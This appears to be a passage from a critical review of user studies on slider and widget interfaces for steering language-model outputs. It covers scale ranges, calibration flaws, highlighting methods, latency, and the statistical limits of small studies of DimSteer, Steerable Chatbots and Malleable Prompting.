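The designers of the three systems chose different scales:

| System | Scale | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|
| DimSteer | −1.5 to 1.5 | The unsteered draft |
| Steerable Chatbots | −100 to 100 | The unsteered chatbot |
| Malleable Prompting | 0 to 3, in steps of 0.5 | The phrase has no effect |

Mallavarapu and Gu tried 15 coefficients between −3 and 3, checked the outputs for fluency and fit to the task, and limited the sliders to between −1.5 and 1.5. Every slider has the same limits, so at its end one slider may hardly change the text while another is close to making it incoherent. Bo and colleagues tested strengths from −30 to 30 in five models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters and limited each model to the range in which it still wrote well. Users see this range as a scale from −100 to 100 for every model, which hides the coefficient's arbitrary units.

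In Malleable Prompting, a slider for "funny" has only one pole. At 0 the model writes as if the word weren't in the prompt, and at 1, the default, it writes as it would for the prompt as typed. Higher settings exaggerate the effect. The designers left out negative settings because users would have trouble interpreting them. A negative setting for "funny" could mean serious, sad or dull. Using one pole avoids this ambiguity, but users lose half the possible range.

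A slider's zero setting isn't necessarily neutral either. In an illustration by Bo and colleagues, the unsteered chatbot suggests jewellery from Tiffany's when asked for Mother's Day gifts. A user who wanted something moderately priced would have to move the slider toward "budget", even though the middle of the scale seems to represent moderate prices.

What the user types can also change the output at a given setting. Bo and colleagues added sentences stating a preference to 30 everyday requests while steering five models. For cost, these sentences made a significant difference only in Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers therefore used in their user study. In the other four models, a user who asked for something cheaper without moving the slider might have seen little change.

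The remaining choice is how to convert the slider's number into a coefficient. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) covers 51 image-generation interfaces and finds that most map each control to one operation on the model in a fixed way. In two of the slider systems, each slider step moves the same distance inside the model, but equal distances there can produce very unequal visible changes. The paper proposes varying that distance so that each slider step makes about the same visible difference. For text, the equivalent would be a lookup like the one in *Persona Dosing*, computed for each slider. DimSteer and Malleable Prompting use the slider's number directly as the coefficient.

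### Previews, comparison, reset and delay

A writer can't tell from a label such as "Atmosphere" exactly what a slider will do, so DimSteer shows examples of both ends beside each slider. These examples come from unsteered drafts, so text generated at either end of the slider may read differently. Malleable Prompting has no such previews, and one participant said that for a quality like "professional" they had to "test the maximum first" before they could interpret the settings in between. The paper suggests showing examples of both ends.

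After moving a slider, the user needs to see how the text changed. DimSteer can mark every word added, deleted or altered since the baseline draft. This is a good check for side effects, but it may overstate them, because a model that regenerates the whole text with random sampling changes some words regardless of the slider.

Malleable Prompting instead highlights the words that a particular slider encouraged or discouraged. For each word it computes

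$$\phi = \frac{\text{probability with all sliders as set}}{\text{probability with this slider at 0 and the others as set}}$$

A $\phi$ above 1 means that the slider made the word more likely. If "glitter" has a probability of 0.09 with the "funny" slider on and 0.01 with it off, $\phi$ is 9. The designers checked whether the highlights predicted what would happen when the slider moved again. The probability of a highlighted word changed in the expected direction 81.4% of the time, against 67.2% for words without a highlight. When they moved a different slider, the figure for highlighted words was 60.8%, so the highlights carry information about the particular slider. Three of the 12 participants found the highlights too fine-grained and wanted units larger than words, and one of them said they judged tone from the whole text.

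A writer would have good reason to leave an unfamiliar slider alone if its effects were hard to undo. In DimSteer, one click resets a slider to zero. Malleable Prompting draws a map of earlier versions, with a new branch whenever the user adds a preference or widget. Clicking a version restores both its prompt and its settings.

The main weakness of these interfaces is delay. In the DimSteer study, a new draft took 14.9 seconds on average after a slider moved, and a control that the writer defined took 19.4 seconds to build. The software sends a request only after the slider stops, so the writer can't watch the text change while dragging and has to choose a setting, then wait for the result. The model ran on a single modest graphics processor, and faster hardware would shorten the wait.

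### One preference, three ways to set it

Bo and colleagues compared three ways for a chatbot to adopt a person's preference, and a chatbot that had only prompting:

- With the slider, the user picks a value and can change it at any time.
- With calibration, the user compares pairs of responses before the conversation, and the software works out a setting that then stays fixed.
- With automatic learning, the software adjusts the setting after each message. A complaint that the gifts are too expensive, for example, moves it toward "budget".

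Fourteen people used all four, each for a different task: finding gifts, a holiday, a restaurant and recipes. The preferences concerned cost, touristy or hip places, Asian or American food, and suitability for children or adults. Participants first rated their own preferences from 1 to 10. The researchers feared that adjusting several preferences at once would make the model unstable, so they never required anyone to adjust more than one at a time.

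To measure the preference that a response expressed, Bo and colleagues compared it with Yelp reviews. For cost, they collected several hundred positive reviews of cheap places and several hundred of expensive ones. A separate program turns each text into a list of numbers $e$, and the score is

$$\text{expressed preference} = \cos(e, \bar{e}_{+}) - \cos(e, \bar{e}_{-})$$

where $\bar{e}_{+}$ and $\bar{e}_{-}$ are the averages for the two sets of reviews. A response that resembles the reviews of expensive restaurants more than those of cheap ones scores above zero. The correlations were:

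| Interface | Setting and expressed preference | Stated and expressed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Calibration | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Automatic learning | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prompting alone | none | 0.11 |

Steering does better in the second column of figures, and calibration does best. But in the first column, the calibrated setting had almost no relation to what the chatbot then said, so it can hardly explain why the responses matched users' preferences so well. The likely reason, according to Bo and colleagues, is that when calibration went wrong, people kept typing what they wanted until the chatbot complied.

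One participant's calibration ended at −75, far toward "budget", although this person wanted luxury and had to keep asking for reputable or designer options. The procedure makes this mistake easy. If the user slightly prefers one response, the software moves the other response's setting halfway toward the preferred one's, and after two or three rounds it averages the two settings. Suppose the settings start at −100 and 100, and the user slightly prefers the cheaper suggestions twice, perhaps because the gifts are more original. The second setting moves to 0 and then to −50, so the average is −75. After the first choice, no later answer could have brought the result above 0. A better procedure would let a later choice widen the search again, or show the result and ask the user to confirm it.

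The correlations are also less certain than they look. Their p-values are consistent with an analysis that treats every turn of a conversation as a separate observation, but turns from the same person share that person's stated preference. With only 14 independent observations, the 95% interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.85 for calibration and from −0.45 to 0.60 for prompting. Bo and colleagues left out the first two turns for the prompting and learning chatbots, to give them time to pick up the preference. This favored those two chatbots, which makes the lower correlation for prompting a little more convincing.

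The versions differed less in people's ratings than in the correlations. No steered version differed significantly from prompting in satisfaction, perceived control or willingness to use the chatbot again. People expected all three steered versions to remember their preferences better than the prompted version, but the study had no later session to test whether they would.

All 14 participants chose one of the steered versions as their favourite. Six chose the slider, five automatic learning and three calibration. If they had chosen at random among the four versions, there would have been about a 2% chance that nobody chose prompting, so this is some evidence that people liked having some kind of control. Bo and colleagues also found that participants were more satisfied with their favourite version than with prompting. That comparison is biased because it uses the best of each person's three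 ratings for the steered versions but only one rating for prompting.

The interviews help explain the split. One participant liked to set the price level with the slider and settle everything else in conversation. Others preferred to say what came to mind and let the system adapt. But one felt judged when the chatbot displayed a preference it had inferred, and two wanted to edit what it had learned. A participant who disliked the bare number on the slider thought calibration avoided the problem that a user and an AI can define the same word differently. This problem applies to any slider with a one-word label. Comparing whole responses avoids it if people choose between them for the reason the software assumes.

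### Sliders that come from the model's drafts

DimSteer offers a writer one to three sliders for each prompt. For a Slack message about a production crash, the sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness". If none fits, the writer can type the name of another quality, and the software builds a slider for it from contrasting examples.

Making new sliders for each prompt keeps the panel small but gives the writer less chance to learn how they behave. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off for an image generator whose pictures depend on 512 numbers or more. A set of sliders for one neighbourhood of similar pictures can be smaller than the large set needed for all pictures, but the user first has to find the right neighbourhood. For photographs of wild animals, six local axes described the pictures more closely than eight global ones. In DimSteer, the prompt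 selects the neighbourhood, so the writer doesn't have to search for it. But a slider called "Formality" may behave differently in the next task, and Mallavarapu and Gu advise designers not to present such controls as fixed properties of the model.

Sixteen people with prompting experience tested DimSteer. Each person revised five drafts with typed instructions and the same five with sliders, and half of them began with each method. Four of the prompts were the same for everyone, and the fifth was the participant's own. Both interfaces used the same small model and could mark changes between drafts. In the slider condition, participants were told to use the sliders instead of typing instructions, although DimSteer normally allows both.

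| Measure | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median workload (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Median frustration (1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Mean time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Median perceived success (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |

All 16 participants reported a lower workload and finished faster with the sliders. They also made more revisions, so each one must have taken less time. If the model took about 12 seconds to carry out an instruction, the average for first drafts, participants spent roughly 86 seconds on each instruction apart from waiting. The same estimate for the sliders is 28 seconds per change. The sliders mostly reduced the time spent thinking and typing, since waiting took a little longer with them.

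Lower effort didn't clearly make people feel more in control. Nine people felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typed instructions. They split eight to eight on which interface they would rather use for their own writing. Those who preferred typing valued being able to explain exactly what they wanted, and several people asked for both methods together. The ban on typing allowed a test of the sliders alone, but it probably also lowered the sense of control.

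Participants were unsure whether the sliders changed only what their labels said. Their median rating was 4.5 out of 7, which didn't differ reliably from the neutral midpoint of 4. Consistent with this doubt, more participants used the view that marks changes when working with sliders (thirteen, nine of whom kept it open throughout) than when typing (eleven, six of whom kept it open throughout). The ratings show that people suspected side effects, but measuring those effects would take a separate test of the texts.

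### Did people recognise wishes they could not have named?

Mallavarapu and Gu's main claim is that sliders help users recognise changes they want but would not have thought to request. Participants said what they meant to change before seeing the sliders. They then agreed strongly that the sliders offered changes they wanted (a median of 6.5 out of 7) and disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt (a median of 2). Some of their comments show how the labels helped. One participant wanted a message to have more seriousness and recognised "Formality" as the word for it. Another wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and liked a slider called "Dissonance", whose effect they had not known how to describe.

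The first case is mild, since "more seriousness" would have worked as an instruction. The second fits the principle better. It is less clear how common such cases are, because people answered the question about their own prompts after using the sliders, when it is hard to tell what they would have thought of without them.

A smaller test by the same researchers gave more moderate results. Eight other people saw DimSteer's labels for the four shared prompts alongside labels that a commercial chatbot, GPT-5.6 Luna, had suggested for the same tasks, without being told which set was which. They believed they would have thought of 52% of DimSteer's labels themselves, compared with 68% of the chatbot's. The 52% figure doesn't fit well with the near-unanimous answers in the main study. Without the labels that appeared in both sets, such as "Enthusiasm", the figures were 28% and 52%, so sampling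 the model's drafts does seem to produce less obvious ideas.

DimSteer's less obvious ideas weren't more useful, however. People judged 81% of its labels useful, compared with 84% of the chatbot's. When they had to choose a whole set, they chose DimSteer's in 21 of 32 cases, but all 32 choices came from only eight people. Five of them leaned toward DimSteer, one leaned toward the chatbot and two had no preference. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. They also judged only the labels, without moving a slider. A designer could therefore get equally useful suggestions from a single request to a chatbot, with no access to activations, so the main reason to use discovery is that it produces surprising labels.

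### Sliders made from the user's own words

Malleable Prompting has a more modest aim for its sliders. The user already knows that the text should be funny and wants to settle how funny. For every token, the software runs the model on the prompt with and without that word and compares the results:

$$\log p_{\lambda} = \log p_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

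Here $\lambda$ is the position of the slider, and the software rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose "glitter" has a probability of 0.01 without "funny" and 0.03 with it. Adding "funny" triples the probability, so before rescaling, a setting of 2 gives 0.01 × 3² = 0.09 and a setting of 3 gives 0.27.

This method needs no examples or training, and it works for any phrase the model can interpret. However, it needs the full list of next-token probabilities, and each slider adds another run of the model for every token. With several sliders, the software measures each one's effect separately against the basic task, then adds up the effects. If "funny" and "sarcastic" each triple the probability of "glitter", the two together multiply it by nine, even if a prompt containing both words would raise it much less. Sliders for similar qualities can therefore reinforce each other,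 as overlapping directions do in activation space.

Some preferences don't come in degrees, so the system also has widgets other than sliders. A toggle switches a phrase on or off, a dropdown replaces a phrase with an alternative, such as "camera" for "battery", and a stepper changes a quantity, such as the number of paragraphs. The dropdown and stepper only rewrite the prompt. Slightly more than half of the widgets participants created were sliders, mainly for tone, and they made 86% of all later adjustments with these sliders.

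The designers compared their sliders with written ratings such as "formality: 2/7". A judge model rated the strength of each quality from 1 to 7, and its ratings agreed moderately with the designers' own. Each step up the scale raised the judge's rating by an average of 0.61 points with the sliders and 0.32 with the written ratings. A perfectly calibrated control would raise it by 1. But the test spread the seven levels over values of $\lambda$ from −10 to 10, while the slider given to users ran only from 0 to 3. If the levels were evenly spaced, they were 3.33 apart, so the users' entire slider covers less than one step. Ending the slider at 3 is sensible because the effect stopped growing at about 3.33, but the test then gives almost no evidence about how even the steps are within the slider's range.

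Twelve people tried to reproduce given texts, once with Malleable Prompting and once in an ordinary chat with the same model, Qwen3-8B. Each text had three versions, and two raters checked four preferences in each version without knowing which interface had produced it. On average, participants met 3.61 of the four preferences with Malleable Prompting's widgets and 3.31 in the chat. The gain is small, about one more preference out of twelve over a whole task, but it was measured on the finished text, whereas the DimSteer study has only people's own ratings of success. Giving users a target text makes the task artificial, because they can see the answer and don't have to discover what they want.

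People rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with Malleable Prompting and 4.08 in the chat. This may differ from DimSteer's nearly even split because the widgets sit inside a prompt that users can still edit. Five of the twelve participants edited the prompt when no widget fitted. Most participants preferred plain prompting for simple tasks and widgets for work on style.

### Controls from companies

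Goodfire's tools give developers access to thousands of sparse autoencoder features, with no obvious place to start. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* presents a 2025 interface for people without technical training, built on Goodfire's Ember software and Llama 3.1 8B. Its designers thought existing tools overwhelmed people with choices. In user tests, they found that the most valuable use for laypeople was creating a persona for a particular purpose, so they simplified the controls around that. The interface also lets people compare responses to see the effect of steering. A persona is a sensible starting point because someone who wants a patient tutor can recognise one far more easily than the features that would produce it.

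Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* presents feature steering as an addition to prompting for cases where prompting is not enough. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an informal test of Goodfire's tools in early 2025, concluded that prompting was the cheapest and most reliable control.

Microsoft's Promptions software, which developers can use free of charge, adds controls to an existing chat system. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with closed models. A component reads the user's prompt and generates radio buttons, checkboxes and toggles, and the user's choices refine the prompt. For a question about a piece of code, the options could cover the length of the explanation and the reader's experience. Each option is in words, so users can read what they are requesting. However, the options are separate choices, and the model determines how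 much "brief" differs from "detailed".

In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (2024), 16 people compared generated controls with fixed ones. They preferred the generated ones, which gave them more control and made it easier to supply context, but they still found it hard to work out how a particular control would affect the response. DimSteer's users were similarly unsure about activation sliders, so the difficulty isn't unique to steering activations.

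### Separating the slider from everything around it

The three main studies are alike in size and in the kind of model they used:

| Study | People | Model | Time on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | 14 | Gemma 2 9B | About 5 minutes per conversation |
| Mallavarapu and Gu | 16 | Qwen3.5-4B | 3 to 6 minutes per draft |
| *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* | 12 | Qwen3-8B | Up to 15 minutes for three versions |

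Studies this small can detect a large difference, such as the fall in workload with DimSteer, but when they find no significant difference, that is only weak evidence that none exists. If two thirds of users preferred sliders, a study of 16 people would often miss it. Participants could presumably also tell which interface the researchers had built, which may have led them to rate it more favourably, especially on effort and satisfaction.

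Small models probably make prompting look worse than it would in a current commercial chatbot, as the AxBench results for two sizes of Gemma suggest. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline was weak because it didn't help people express their preferences. Short tasks could bias the results either way. People can learn to use a slider in five minutes, but someone who writes with the same controls for a month would discover their quirks and might come to rely on them or stop using them.

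None of the three studies tested the slider by itself. DimSteer users had both sliders and suggestions about what to change, while users of plain prompting had neither. Malleable Prompting came with suggested preferences, highlights and a map of versions, any of which could have produced part of the gain. A study of another widget-based tool comes closest to a stricter comparison. *PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) let writers arrange widgets for parts of a story, and 18 people rated it above a chat interface on an index of support for creativity. In a later version of the work, it also beat Wordcraft, a structured writing tool, so its advantage can't come only from the shortcomings of chat.

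An experiment with four groups would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the sliders. Two groups would see labels that DimSteer had discovered, and two would see labels that a chatbot had suggested. In each pair, one group would get sliders and the other would get buttons that send a written instruction, such as "more direct". If the buttons saved as much effort as the sliders, most of DimSteer's benefit would come from showing people what they could change, which a designer could do without steering activations.
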